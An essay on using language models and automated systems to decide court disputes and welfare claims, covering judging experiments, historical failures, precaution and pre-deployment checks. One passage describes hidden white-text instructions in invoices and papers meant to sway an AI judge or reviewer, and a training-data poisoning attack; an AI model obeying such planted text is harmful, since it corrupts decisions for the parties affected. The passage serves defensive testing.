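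That all-or-nothing response is a more serious problem for a court than a preference for rules. Suppose a tenant pays her rent a day late because her bank's system failed, and the lease lets the landlord evict her. A judge might look for a lawful way to excuse the delay. If a model has to be told beforehand whether to follow the lease or do justice, whoever writes the instruction makes the difficult part of the decision.

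### The follow-up with GPT-5

In a second study, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran repeated an experiment that Daniel Klerman and Spamann had run with 61 federal judges. The task was to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied to an invented car accident. The researchers varied which party was more sympathetic, where the accident happened, and whether the court sat in Wyoming or South Dakota.

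The court's location mattered because Wyoming has a firm rule of applying the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a looser standard, which applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. The researchers took that to be the state where both drivers lived.

Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* gives the results for models released in 2025.

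| Decision-maker | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

Sympathy had no significant effect on GPT-5 or, this time, on the judges. They still differed greatly in following the law, but this difference depended heavily on the model, so "language models are formalists" is too broad a conclusion.

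A model could score about 50% by guessing, or by always choosing the law of the place of the accident, an answer that would be right every time in Wyoming and wrong every time in South Dakota. The guessing model would be useless, but the other would have one consistent error that a test could identify.

The judges' 52% is also weaker evidence of poor judgment than it seems, because an "error" here means departing from what the researchers considered the correct law, and South Dakota's standard gives judges some discretion. The judges followed the law more often in Wyoming, which has a firm rule, but the difference was not statistically significant. It is also hard to interpret. According to the French article on GPT-5, the firm rule always pointed to the law of the place of the accident and the looser standard to the law of the drivers' home, so a judge who simply preferred the law of the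 accident would have seemed to follow the rule more faithfully than the standard.

### The same case told differently

A court needs to reach the same decision when the same story is told in different words or in a different order. People often fail to do this. Wills, who studies legal judgement, notes that the order of evidence influences even judges. Wording and order can change a model's answer too, and if every court uses the same model, a lawyer who discovers the weakness can exploit it in every case.

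A court can test whether a model is influenced by irrelevant details by changing those details and comparing its rulings. *LLMs on Trial* (2025), which uses Chinese cases, varies the presiding judge's religion, savings and place of registration, among other details. If a thief's sentence rises when the judge is a Buddhist, the model has made an error. The test is inexpensive because nobody needs to know the correct sentence to detect this.

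*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) had language models play jurors with different backgrounds in controversial criminal cases. The jurors' first impressions tended to persist, an emotional statement from the defendant could help or hurt him, and the jurors' ideology or affinity with the defendant influenced their decisions. These results are compatible with the finding that GPT-4o ignored sympathy, because these models had been told to play particular people. But they suggest that the formalism in Posner and Saran's experiments may not hold under different instructions.

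The effect of skilled advocacy is harder to test for, because a good argument is supposed to influence a judge. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), one model writes arguments for both sides and another decides the case as an American, English or Irish court should. A tester could give one side a strong advocate and the other a weak one, then swap the advocates. If the winner changes in a case where the law is clear, presentation is affecting the judging model's decision.

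In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (AAA) launched a Resolution Simulator, which runs one party's submissions through the AI arbitrator's logic and returns a private, non-binding decision. This could help a builder see that his claim is hopeless before he pays to bring it. It could also let a large company test ten versions of its argument and submit the one that gets the most favorable decision. The other side may not know about this, and a small firm in its first arbitration will probably not have tested its own argument.

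### Citations and hidden instructions

Language models sometimes invent court cases. Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says* describes three American examples from early 2026 of lawyers filing false citations, including one motion with at least eight. GPT-5 invented nothing in the car accident experiment. One likely reason is that its task was narrow and familiar, whereas the lawyers needed support for whatever their clients wanted to argue.

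Software can check fairly easily whether a cited case exists, but checking whether a real case supports the sentence that cites it is harder. A reviewer with five days will probably catch an invented Supreme Court ruling but may miss a real one that the draft slightly misstates.

The parties' documents can also contain instructions to the model. A contractor might add white text to the white background of an invoice, telling the AI to treat the amount as undisputed. A person wouldn't see the text, but a program that extracts text from the invoice would include it in the model's input. In 2025 journalists found academic papers with similar hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to praise them.

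Converting each page to an image and reading only what is visible would block instructions hidden in white text, but not a visible instruction on page 340 of an appendix. A court or the American Arbitration Association could test for both by planting such instructions in the files of closed cases and checking whether the draft rulings change. They should do this before the system handles a real dispute, because opponents in a lawsuit have more reason to plant instructions than most users of a language model do.

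A party could also tamper with the data used to train the model. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges?* describes a panel at which a speaker cited research by Google computer scientists in which spending $60 on expired web domains was enough to plant a false fact in a model's training data. An insurer with thousands of similar claims might try this, though a builder with a $20,000 claim probably wouldn't.

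### Whether the reasons are the real ones

In an April 2026 lecture, Posner said that AI systems give plausible legal arguments but that it is unclear whether those arguments drive their decisions, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. A losing party uses the written reasons to decide whether to appeal, and an appeal court uses them to look for mistakes. If those reasons did not influence the result, correcting them may not correct the decision.

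Posner thinks human judges also justify their decisions differently from how they reach them. For example, a judge may decide a case because they disliked a witness, but justify the ruling with a limitation period. He thinks models learn only the justifications.

A model's stated reasons are easier to test than a judge's because the model can decide the same case again. Suppose a model drafts a ruling against a builder and gives as its reason that he gave notice on day 31 of a 30-day period. A tester can change the date to day 29 and run the case again. If the builder still loses, but for a different stated reason, the late notice did not determine the original decision. Nobody can run that test on a judge who remembers the case. Katz and Zamir found that requiring reasons affected people's decisions but had little effect on their models', which suggests that asking a model to explain itself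 is a weak safeguard.

In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) makes the stronger objection that even a system that accurately predicted a good judge's decisions would be undesirable, because its predictions would come from correlations such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. On this view, passing the test with the changed date would not be enough. That standard seems too demanding for a dispute over an unpaid invoice. If the result reliably changes when a legally relevant fact changes, and stays the same when an irrelevant one changes, the reasons would give most litigants what they need.

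### From a correct answer to fitness to rule

The second experiment is too narrow to show that GPT-5 would make a better judge than the 61 judges. GPT-5's perfect score comes from eight versions of one invented accident, however many times the researchers ran each. Klerman and Spamann's study was also public before OpenAI released GPT-5, so the model's training data may have included the problem. A fairer test would use new disputes from several areas of law, with answers that experts agreed on beforehand.

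The experiment also gave GPT-5 the facts, but in many real cases the parties dispute them. For example, a homeowner says the roof leaked from the first week, the roofer says it was sound until she had solar panels fitted, and the photographs are undated. A judge or arbitrator then has to decide whom to believe and what further evidence to ask for. The AAA sensibly avoids part of this difficulty by accepting only cases without live witnesses, but documents can conflict too, and its arbitrator may not look beyond what the parties submit.

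Hard cases may have no agreed answer against which to check a model's ruling. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) asked 32 models how they would have voted in 1,749 cases that the US Supreme Court decided between 2006 and 2026, and used the pattern of votes to place models and justices on a single ideological scale. When the justices split five to four, the choice of model could decide the case, much as the choice of a justice does. A court might choose a model because it was cheaper, without the public process through which a president and the Senate choose justices.

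The company that makes the model also influences its decisions. Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025), in *Judges Shouldn’t Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text*, object that private interests shape these systems. They were writing about judges who ask a model what a word means, as one federal appellate judge did when he asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". The objection is stronger when the model proposes the whole ruling. A company could change how the model treats insurance exclusions through an update no court requested.

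Law also develops through disagreement. If a hundred judges face a new question, such as who is liable when a delivery robot injures someone, some will get it wrong, the losers will appeal, and a higher court will settle the point. A single model might give the same answer in all hundred cases. That is fairer in one sense, but if the answer is wrong, people will have fewer conflicting rulings to help them notice the error. Katz and Zamir found far less variation among their models' decisions than among people's. They consider consistency generally a virtue but warn that it has shortcomings.

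*Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence* questions the assumption behind much of this research, that a system which reproduces a judge's outcomes and reasons could replace the judge without significantly changing the legal system. Courts also give people a hearing, for example, and make someone answerable for the result.

*Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) argues that all but the most trivial or routine cases require a chance to explain oneself, a decision by a human, an explanation and an appeal. Part of the argument is that those who judge should be liable to be judged in the same way. Unlike a language model, a judge who orders an eviction could in principle be evicted herself. Showing that the model is more accurate would not refute this argument, because it is not about accuracy. Posner puts the point more plainly for evenly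 balanced cases: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

### Small disputes

The strongest argument for letting a model decide disputes applies to people who would otherwise never reach a judge. For example, a client owes a cleaner $900 and has stopped answering her. A lawyer would cost more than that, and a day in court would cost her a day's pay. She will probably give up, and the client will win without anyone looking at the evidence. Her alternative to the model is no decision at all, so a system that is right 90% of the time could be a large improvement, even if a good judge would be right more often.

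In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, Lat suggests that courts try AI rulings in minor cases if everyone consents. He was contesting a traffic ticket and would have accepted an immediate ruling from a "judge-bot" instead of waiting for his trial. The due process argument is partly compatible with this, since it doesn't apply to trivial and routine cases.

Consent is meaningful only if people can realistically refuse. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* describes a hypothetical state that offers disability claimants an extra $20 a month if they let a machine-learning program end their benefits without appeal. A claimant who is short of money might well accept. The AAA's AI process is less troubling, because a respondent who has not already agreed to it can insist on an ordinary arbitrator. But a company could write the process into its standard contract, and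 a customer who signed might not learn this until something went wrong.

The AAA's price also rules out the disputes for which the argument is strongest. The cleaner would have to pay $2,500 to claim $900. The award can require the losing side to pay the costs, but she would have to pay first and might not get the money back.

A small-claims court could use a language model to issue free rulings within days, based on documents and messages that both sides can see, and let either side request a fresh hearing before a human judge. Requesting a hearing would have to be easy, because otherwise people with lawyers will do it more often than people without them. The court could also send a random sample of the uncontested rulings to a judge, since people who lose and don't request a hearing may have been wronged too. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Martin, 2026) proposes a secure test environment,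 controlled by the judiciary, where a court could first try such a system on closed cases.

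## Whether the cases justify precaution

Language models have not been deciding disputes long enough to leave much of a record, so the table compares eight older systems that have.

| System | What it computed | Who could change the result | Source of error | Time to detection | Who detected it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa's relief grant | Eligibility | Nobody at the bank check; appeals barred new evidence | Every deposit counted as income; outdated databases | 33 months from the online rules to the ruling | Applicants, then the High Court | Court struck down the checks; appeal pending |
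| Arkansas home care | Weekly hours of care | Nobody | Software ignored diabetes and miscoded cerebral palsy | Almost 10 months for diabetes | Claimants' lawyer, at trial | State replaced the program in 2019 |
| Robodebt | Welfare debts | Nobody before most notices; a tribunal later, one debt at a time | Unlawful income averaging | Known before launch, but the scheme ran for over 4 years | The government's own lawyers | Refunds and two settlements |
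| Australian job-seeker penalties | Cancelled payments | Officers could accept an excuse but did not use their new discretion | Software did not follow a change in the law | 17 months, and 27 until the pause | Outside lawyers working on another issue | Pause, case reviews, compensation |
| Australian aged care | Funding level and priority in the queue | Nobody, for ongoing home support | No power to correct a bad result; clinical accuracy unknown | Complaints within months, official findings after almost 12 | Older people and families, then the Ombudsman | Referral routes and a review, but no override |
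| Amsterdam's Smart Check | Which claims to investigate | Staff | Bias, first against one group and then another | Months | The city's own tests | City ended the project |
| Britain's advances model | Fraud risk of a request | Staff | Unexplained disparities between groups | Made public about 3 years after launch | The department's own tests | Continued use, with fairness analyses |
| Dane County's bail score | Risk, and a bail recommendation | Commissioner | Weak prediction, no clear harm | About 7 years from the start of the trial to final results | Researchers | None; the county had already extended its use |

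In each of the five systems that refused, cut or set support, staff had little or no power to correct a wrong result before it took effect. Outsiders usually exposed the fault, sometimes by luck. In Amsterdam, Britain and Dane County, where staff could reject the output, the weaknesses were found because someone set out to measure them. The software's complexity made little difference. Amsterdam discovered bias in a learned model within months, while Robodebt's division by 26 lasted more than four years.

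The table shows how systems fail, but not how often. Cases become public through lawsuits, inquiries and news reports, and a system that pays people correctly rarely prompts any of these. If Norway's early automated housing benefits went well, hardly anyone outside Norway had a reason to write about them. The detection times are also a poor guide to the average, because faults that staff catch in the first week rarely make the news and faults that nobody has caught aren't in the table.

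### The argument for examining systems first

The precautionary argument is that a system capable of serious harm should not decide cases until someone has examined it. It has five premises.

1. A wrong decision about support, debt or liberty does serious harm that is hard to undo.
2. One defect in a system repeats across many cases.
3. Without an operator who can override the result, nobody stops it.
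4. The people it harms are poorly placed to object.
5. Examining the system beforehand costs little by comparison.

Mazur (2019), in *Automated Decision-Making and the Precautionary Principle in EU Law*, supports the case for precaution by comparing automated decisions to projects that affect the natural environment. Both can have unforeseen consequences for whole communities. EU data-protection law has already borrowed one safeguard from environmental law, the duty to assess a risky project's impact in advance. But Mazur points out that organisations don't have to publish the assessment and need to involve the people affected only "where appropriate".

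The analogy with pesticides fits learned models better than it fits most entries in the table. It may take decades to find out what a pesticide does to a river, but Arkansas could have found out in a day what its program did to a client with diabetes. A duty to test is therefore easier to justify for benefits software than for pesticides, while a long ban is harder to justify.

Losing care can do harm that later payments cannot repair. Arkansas could restore Tammy Dobbs's hours of care, but she had already gone months without them. But if a computer fails to renew a heating payment and the agency pays it a fortnight late, most people lose little, though someone without savings may have been cold. The severity of the harm depends on what the person loses, for how long, and what else she has to live on, so the premise is truer of some government systems than others.

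Repetition is the clearest difference between a program and a person. *Can Should Computers Replace Judges*, an older essay uploaded in 2024, describes a computer judge that always reaches the same decision on the same facts. This consistency is a virtue when the decision is right, but it also means the computer will repeat a wrong decision whenever the same facts recur. If one nurse overlooks diabetes, some of her own clients suffer, but the same omission in a program may harm clients with diabetes throughout the state.

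Repetition doesn't by itself increase the total harm, though. Suppose 200 nurses assess 8,000 clients, and each nurse, independently of the others, wrongly cuts the care of one client in ten. About 800 people are harmed, the same number as with a program that wrongly cuts one in ten. But the nurses' total is more predictable, because their separate mistakes will nearly always add up to about 800. A new program might be almost faultless or might harm thousands, and the agency won't know which until it checks. A single program is also usually easier to correct, although the repairs to Australia's job-seeker software introduced a new error. *Assessing Automated Administration* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) argues that an agency may find it simpler to modify one algorithm than to retrain many staff.

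People do sometimes try to stop a system that has no operator. Lawyers and tribunal members objected to Robodebt, but none of them could end it. Having an operator doesn't solve the problem either, because reviewers can miss a system's errors for years, as the officers handling job-seeker penalties did.

Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2024) suggest one reason in *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms*. People who see their cases mainly through a tool see only the features its designers chose to represent, so they are unlikely to notice when the model needs to change. Bellenguez and colleagues also argue that experienced staff gradually lose the ability to analyse a decision on their own, but offer no measurements of this. A more accurate version of the third premise is that a faulty system keeps running until someone who understands the fault also has the authority to act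 on it.

The best-supported premise is that people struggle to object to automated decisions. Few appeals succeeded in Arkansas or South Africa, where claimants could not find or submit the evidence they needed. A lawyer can give only limited help to someone who can't learn how the system weighs the answers, as in Loomis's case.

Examination can be as cheap as Brant Fries's check of one client in Arkansas, or part of a project as expensive as Amsterdam's Smart Check. But the expense often matters less than the errors and delays of the old procedure, which stays in use during the examination.

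### A balance of harms, with invented figures

In this example with invented figures, an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year on a disability benefit. Its staff wrongly refuse 8,000 people (8%), and the agency corrects each of these refusals after six months. The people wrongly refused each year therefore lose a total of 4,000 person-years of support (8,000 × 0.5).

A new system wrongly refuses only 5,000 people (5%), but nobody notices the fault that causes its mistakes, so each person waits 2.5 years for a correction. Together they wait 12,500 person-years, about three times the 4,000 person-years under the less accurate staff. The system would do no more harm than the staff only if the agency corrected its mistakes within about ten months (4,000 ÷ 5,000 = 0.8 years).

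Suppose the system also works faster and saves 60,000 eligible people a three-month wait, or 15,000 person-years in total. This outweighs the extra 8,500 person-years lost to wrongful refusals, so people are 6,500 person-years better off with the faulty system than with the staff.

That result depends on several assumptions.

- It treats every person-year as equally bad. Many people can borrow or use savings to get through three months, but few can do so for 2.5 years. If a year within one of the long refusals is more than about 1.5 times as harmful as a year made up of shorter waits, the system does more harm than the staff after all.
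- It assumes that each person waits the full 2.5 years. If the agency discovers the fault 2.5 years after launch and pays everyone at once, the people refused last will hardly have waited. The average wait is then 1.25 years and the loss 6,250 person-years for each year's decisions, which is still more than under the staff.
- It assumes that deciding faster shortens the wait. A program that only makes the final decision would do little for claims that are waiting for evidence, as most in the US veterans department's backlog are.

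On the same figures, a three-month test before launch would forgo a quarter of the year's saving in waiting time, or 3,750 person-years, and staff errors in those months would add a loss of 1,000. If the test found the fault behind the system's wrongful refusals, it would prevent 31,250 person-years of loss over the 2.5 years in which the fault would otherwise have gone unnoticed (12,500 × 2.5). The test is worthwhile if the chance that the system has such a fault is more than about 15% (4,750 ÷ 31,250). If the agency would pay everyone at once, the threshold rises to about 30%.

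The table of cases can't be used to estimate that probability, because most of the cases are failures. But an agency that has never tested its system has little basis for assuming the probability is below 15%.

### Systems that may only approve

An agency can keep most of the speed and avoid most of the harm if its system may approve claims but never refuse them. A claim that the system can't approve goes to an official, who decides it in the usual way.

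In the invented example, staff now decide the claims of the 5,000 eligible people whom the system would have wrongly refused. Even if staff wrongly refused all of them, those people would wait only six months for a correction, a total loss of 2,500 person-years. The other 60,000 eligible people still get their money three months sooner.

| | Staff decide everything | System decides everything | System approves, staff decide the rest |
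|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 8,000 | 5,000 | At most 5,000 |
| Wait for a correction | 6 months | 2.5 years | 6 months |
| Person-years lost | 4,000 | 12,500 | At most 2,500 |
| Person-years of waiting saved | 0 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Net gain over staff | 0 | 6,500 | At least 16,500 |

Social Security Scotland, which pays Scotland's own benefits, has adopted this rule. According to mygov.scot's *Automated decision making*, it uses automated decisions only where the outcome is favourable to the claimant. For the Scottish Child Payment, a computer checks the criteria and makes the award if the applicant meets them. Otherwise a case worker assesses the claim. As Scotland moves people from British disability benefits to its own, a computer checks their personal details against the award information from the Department for Work and Pensions, and a case worker takes over if the two don't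 match. Under Robodebt, which also compared two sets of government records, a mismatch could become a debt.

The rule does less for people who never apply. Two of the Best Start Grants for families with young children can be awarded automatically, but only to parents who already receive the Scottish Child Payment. For other parents, the computer takes no further action and they have to apply, so a mother who has never heard of the grants gets nothing even though nobody has refused her.

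Some decisions are both approvals and refusals. When Australia's aged-care algorithm puts someone at level 3, it in effect refuses them level 4. Under an approve-only rule, an assessor would have to review everyone who might qualify for a higher level, which could be most people.

A similar problem arises when the budget is fixed, because a low ranking can then have the same effect as a refusal. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes a model for distributing humanitarian aid that is allowed to rank families for human review but not to reject them. It has so far been trained only on synthetic data. If the queue holds 300 families and the money covers 100, the family in 250th place gets nothing unless an official moves it up, and an official who starts at the top may never open its file. The ranking therefore needs as much testing as an automated refusal would.

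Automatic approval also lets through some people who don't qualify. If the agency later demands the money back, it may harm them as Robodebt harmed others. The agency should decide before launch which mistaken payments it will write off, at least where it made the mistake and the claimant told the truth.

### The case against precaution

The best-known objection comes from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong precautionary principle, taken literally, forbids every option, because doing nothing is risky too. Keeping a new medicine off the market until its maker proves it safe protects patients from side effects, but others may die of the disease in the meantime. The principle seems to give clear advice only because people look at one of the risks. In a benefits office, they see the risk of the new software and overlook the woman who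 has waited eight months for an official to open her file under a procedure that never had to pass a safety test.

This is a powerful objection to keeping a system out of use until someone proves it safe. It is a much weaker objection to a three-month test, because an agency can estimate the test's cost and compare it with the harm the test might prevent. Sunstein himself favours weighing costs against benefits, and an agency can do that only if it knows how often its system and its staff are wrong.

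Woods, in *Robophobia*, thinks the problem is a prejudice that leads people to tolerate enormous risks from other people but almost none from machines. Patients prefer a human doctor even when researchers tell them the computer is more effective. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona, the governor shut the programme down, although 1,010 people died in the state in 2018 in crashes involving human drivers. Woods thinks an algorithm should be judged by whether it does better than current methods, and finding a flaw in it doesn't settle that.

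That is the right question, but Woods's own examples show how easy it is to answer it wrongly. The 1,010 deaths mean little unless we know how many miles people drove and how few the test cars drove. He also cites Tesla's figure of one crash per 3.34 million miles with its driver-assistance features on, compared with one per 492,000 miles for American cars in general. But Tesla produced its figure itself, and drivers probably use these features most on motorways, where crashes are rarer anyway. A benefits agency would make the same mistake if it compared its system's error rate on simple claims with its staff's error rate on difficult ones.

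Amsterdam is a better example for Woods, because the city dropped a biased model and went back to caseworkers it knew were also biased. But an agency that takes his question seriously has to measure its system's performance before relying on it, which is most of what advocates of precaution want.

Coglianese and Lai set out the evidence against human decision-makers. People tire, forget, favour information that confirms what they already believe, and treat others differently because of their race. Judges' sentences vary systematically with the race of the defendant. Decisions on American disability benefits differ markedly from one official to another, so a claimant's income can depend on which official handles her file. Groups often amplify their members' biases, and the wish to agree can suppress doubts.

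They go too far in concluding that these failings "almost singlehandedly" make the case for AI in government. People are often wrong, but that doesn't show that a particular program is right more often. They cite the bail research described earlier and research suggesting that machine learning could increase the number of water polluters that inspectors identify by as much as 600%. Both are estimates of what an algorithm could achieve, and the bail score in Dane County shows that one in actual use may change little.

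Automation doesn't remove human failings. Officials set aside the legal doubts about Robodebt, much like the group behaviour that Coglianese and Lai describe, and the software then applied their decision to hundreds of thousands of people. Coglianese and Lai also advise administrators to ask whether a tool is likely to outperform existing practice, advice that is sounder than their general case.

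Togo's Novissi cash programme is good evidence for the critics of precaution. It used machine learning on mobile-phone data to find the poorest households. Nowak reports that in rural areas it missed 53% of the people it was meant to reach. The government's alternative, choosing people by where they lived, would have missed 55–67%. A well-calibrated survey of household characteristics would have missed about 37%, but it required a national register that Togo didn't have. Waiting for the better method would have left more poor families without money, although the model's advantage over the best geographic option was small.

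People also die while they wait, as thousands of older Australians did before their home-care funding arrived, and a government can't ignore those deaths when it considers delaying a faster system. But critics of delay need to show that a computer would have shortened the wait. In Australia, a computer was already ordering the queue, and people were waiting because there were too few home-care packages or providers.

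The objections are therefore strongest against long delays and against delaying systems that only approve claims. They are weakest against testing a system that will refuse or cut support and that no operator can correct.

### Decisions that some would never delegate

Someone who accepts the precautionary argument would let a system decide once it had passed its tests. Others think some decisions should stay with people no matter how accurate the system becomes.

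Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, defended this view in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He recalled that John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, had asked him what judges know that we can't tell a computer. McCarthy thought the answer was nothing. Weizenbaum found the question itself obscene. He accepted that computers could make judicial decisions but held that they "ought not be given such tasks", as quoted in *Judging Computation*.

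Their argument continued in April 1976, this time over psychotherapy by computer. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, wrote that a treatment can "cure" people while doing them too much harm, as lobotomy did. He feared that patients treated by a machine would come to see themselves as objects. A better program would not have resolved his objection, because he set no limit on how intelligent a computer could become.

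McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, asked whether writing such a program would be immoral if its makers tested it for effectiveness and side effects with the usual medical precautions. He thought the work premature but saw no reason to rule it out forever. His question, like the precautionary argument, depends on the assumption that testing could settle the matter.

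It also raises a problem for Weizenbaum's position. If machine therapy damages how patients see themselves, researchers could test for that damage as they would for any other side effect. His objection remains one of principle only if treating someone as less than a whole person is wrong even when it has no effect on her. People who believe that should also object to the official who refuses 38 claims a day without reading any of them properly.

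Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, defend a version of this argument that doesn't depend on what computers lack. Their "Non-Delegable Core" covers decisions that concern fundamental rights, use the state's power to coerce, have irreversible consequences, or need a moral judgement nobody can fully specify in advance. They argue that such a decision is legitimate only if a person takes part in making it and answers for it, so checking the outputs afterwards is not enough. A minister or judge can be sacked or overruled, but a program can't bear responsibility, however accurate it is.

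They answer three objections.

- People write the rules that the system follows. They reply that these are exactly the decisions for which nobody can write adequate rules beforehand, so writing the rules is not the same as deciding the case.
- A second AI system could check the first. They reply that this only lengthens the chain, because there is still no person at the end of it.
- A good algorithm can be more consistent than officials, and easier to inspect and challenge. They consider this the strongest objection and accept that the gains are real, but reply that better decisions don't supply somebody to answer for them.

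The third reply is consistent, but it relies on human decision-makers being held to account, and Robodebt casts doubt on that. Engin and colleagues cite the scheme as an illustration because officials removed human review and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable. But people made every important choice in Robodebt, and the anti-corruption commission still referred nobody for prosecution. The scheme is also a poor example of their claim that the better a system performs, the more pressure there is to let it decide, because Robodebt performed badly and the pressure came from the money it was expected to save.

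The scope of their principle is also unclear. They give "a single welfare determination" as an example of a decision it typically covers. Read literally, that would rule out Scotland's automatic child payments, even though paying a mother what she is owed coerces nobody and the agency can reverse the payment. Their criteria fit benefit refusals and cuts much better than payments like these.

If the principle covers only refusals and cuts, an agency paying benefits can satisfy it with little loss to claimants. Suppose the invented system improves until it misses only 1,000 eligible people a year, and the agency corrects its mistakes within six months. If the system decides alone, those people lose 500 person-years of support. If it may only approve claims, staff decide those 1,000 cases, and even if they refuse them all, the loss is still 500 person-years. The agency pays for more officials,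 and a person is responsible for every refusal.

Courts can't use that arrangement because releasing a defendant helps him but may endanger someone else, and a ruling that lets a tenant stay denies her landlord's claim. If a system proved clearly more accurate than judges in such cases, people who hold the principled view would have to accept more wrong rulings to keep a person answerable for each decision.

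## What technologists should analyse before deployment

Before a system decides any claims, technologists have to find out how often it is wrong and what happens to people when it is. They can do this with eight checks, ordered roughly from cheapest to most expensive so that a project that fails an early check doesn't have to pay for the later ones.

In this invented example, an agency receives 100,000 claims a year for a disability allowance. Under the law, a person qualifies if, on most days, she can't safely do at least one of four things without help: wash, dress, cook or get around. Officials approve about 60,000 of the claims and refuse 40,000, and claimants wait four months for an answer.

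A company offers the agency a two-stage system. A language model processes the claim form and medical records, and scores the claimant's difficulty with each of four activities from 0 to 10. A fixed rule then adds up the scores and grants the allowance if the total is 15 or more. The company wants the system to approve and refuse claims without an operator.

| Check | Evidence to keep | Do not launch if |
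|---|---|---|
| 1. Should a computer make this decision at all? | Causes of the present delay; the alternatives | A simpler change would help claimants as much |
| 2. Does the code match the law? | Each legal condition beside the code that applies it; all legal advice | The code omits a condition, or lawyers' doubts remain |
| 3. Do the data measure what the decision depends on? | Comparison of the system's scores with home visits | The data describe something other than the legal condition |
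| 4. How often does the system make each kind of error, and for whom? | The random sample, the reviewers' decisions, error limits for each group | Wrongful refusals could be more common than under staff |
| 5. How does it handle new claims? | Every disagreement with staff in a shadow run, and who was right | It does worse than staff at the decisions it would make alone |
| 6. Can operators override it, and do they? | Operators' decisions with and without its scores | They make more errors with the scores than without |
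| 7. Can claimants understand and contest a result? | Trial letters, practice appeals, every version of the software | Claimants can't find a planted mistake, or the agency can't reproduce a result |
| 8. Can the agency notice a fault, switch off and repair the damage? | Shutdown rehearsals; records linking each decision to a software version | The old procedure can't take over, or the agency can't list the people affected |

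No single test is enough, because decisions go wrong in different ways. Landau and colleagues mention biased training data, code that doesn't reflect the law, wrong or irrelevant facts about a person, and officials who misread an unclear recommendation. Some tools also make mistakes in a certain share of cases, even when everyone uses them properly.

Technologists should organise the evidence so that an outsider can follow it. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), a proposal to the Council of Europe, suggests an "assurance case", a structured argument that ties each claim about a system to the evidence for it. If the agency claims that its system rarely refuses eligible people, the assurance case would have to cite the sample, the reviewers' decisions and the resulting error rate. This would make unsupported claims easy to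 spot.

### 1. Whether to automate at all

To shorten waits, the agency first needs to know why people wait. In a sample of files, a typical claim waits two months for doctors' letters and another two for an official. Software can do little about the letters, but many of the claims that officials eventually approve had enough evidence in the documents that arrived on the first day, so a computer could pay those people almost four months sooner.

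An agency should compare an automated system with hiring more officials or asking for fewer letters. Landau and colleagues made 17 recommendations after a workshop of government officials, technology companies and advocates. They say that designers should always consider not deploying an automated system, and suggest that agencies start with low-risk systems, which harm nobody if they malfunction. A program that tells claimants when a page of the form is missing would be a good first project.

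Officials should also be clear about whether they want to enrol more people or fewer. If the business case for the allowance system relies on a drop in awards, the agency needs evidence that many current awards are wrong, because otherwise it would be counting wrongful refusals as savings.

The National Academy of Social Insurance's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technology, and Disability Benefits* (2025) proposes prioritising human decisions in American disability claims. This is a strong reason to be wary of the company's plan to refuse claims automatically, but a weaker reason to oppose using automation to pay obviously eligible people sooner.

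### 2. Whether the code matches the law

A lawyer lists every condition in the Act, and a technologist shows her the code that applies each one. They then write a few dozen test claims and agree on the correct legal answers before running them.

The company's rule fails almost at once. A man who can't get around at all, but washes, dresses and cooks without difficulty, scores 10 points. The law entitles him to the allowance because one activity is enough, but the system refuses him because he has fewer than 15 points. The company's programmers could have tested the code for months without noticing the error, because their specification also requires 15 points. They change the rule so that 7 points on any one activity are enough.

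The new rule has another gap. A woman with epilepsy can cook, but not safely, because she might have a seizure at the stove. If the language model scores only physical difficulty, she gets a 0. Landau and colleagues say that automated criteria must never displace the criteria in the law, and that a claimant must be able to present relevant evidence that the software ignores. The company therefore has the model score danger as well as difficulty.

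The agency should repeat this check whenever Parliament amends the Act. Doing so would have prevented the unlawful cancellation of job seekers' payments in Australia. The agency should also send all legal advice, including unfavourable drafts, to whoever approves the launch. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended much the same for budget proposals.

### 3. Whether the data measure the right thing

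A woman with multiple sclerosis sees her doctor only on days when she is well enough to travel. Her doctor has recorded that she "walks unaided", so the model gives her 2 points for getting around. On most days she can't reach her bathroom. The model scored the records correctly, but they cover only her good days.

To look for gaps in the records, the agency sends experienced assessors to visit 200 claimants. The assessors score the same four activities as the model without seeing its scores, and a technologist compares the two sets. If the model's scores are consistently too low for people with fluctuating conditions, training it on more records of the same kind won't help. The agency adds a two-week diary to the claim form and repeats the visits.

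Assessors make mistakes too, so two of them should separately visit some of the same people. If their scores often differ by three points, a one-point difference between an assessor and the model is weak evidence that the model is wrong.

People with multiple sclerosis could have predicted this problem before anyone built the model. That is a practical reason to follow Landau and colleagues' advice to involve the people affected from the first discussions, and to make a special effort to include disabled people. Landau and colleagues would also include the lawyers who handle appeals, who see the same mistakes in many cases.

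### 4. Error rates, and what a clean sample can't show

The agency now measures wrongful refusals and wrongful grants on closed claims that the company didn't use for training. It picks the claims at random, because the company could leave out difficult ones if it made the selection. Two officials decide each claim afresh without seeing the system's result, and a third settles any disagreement.

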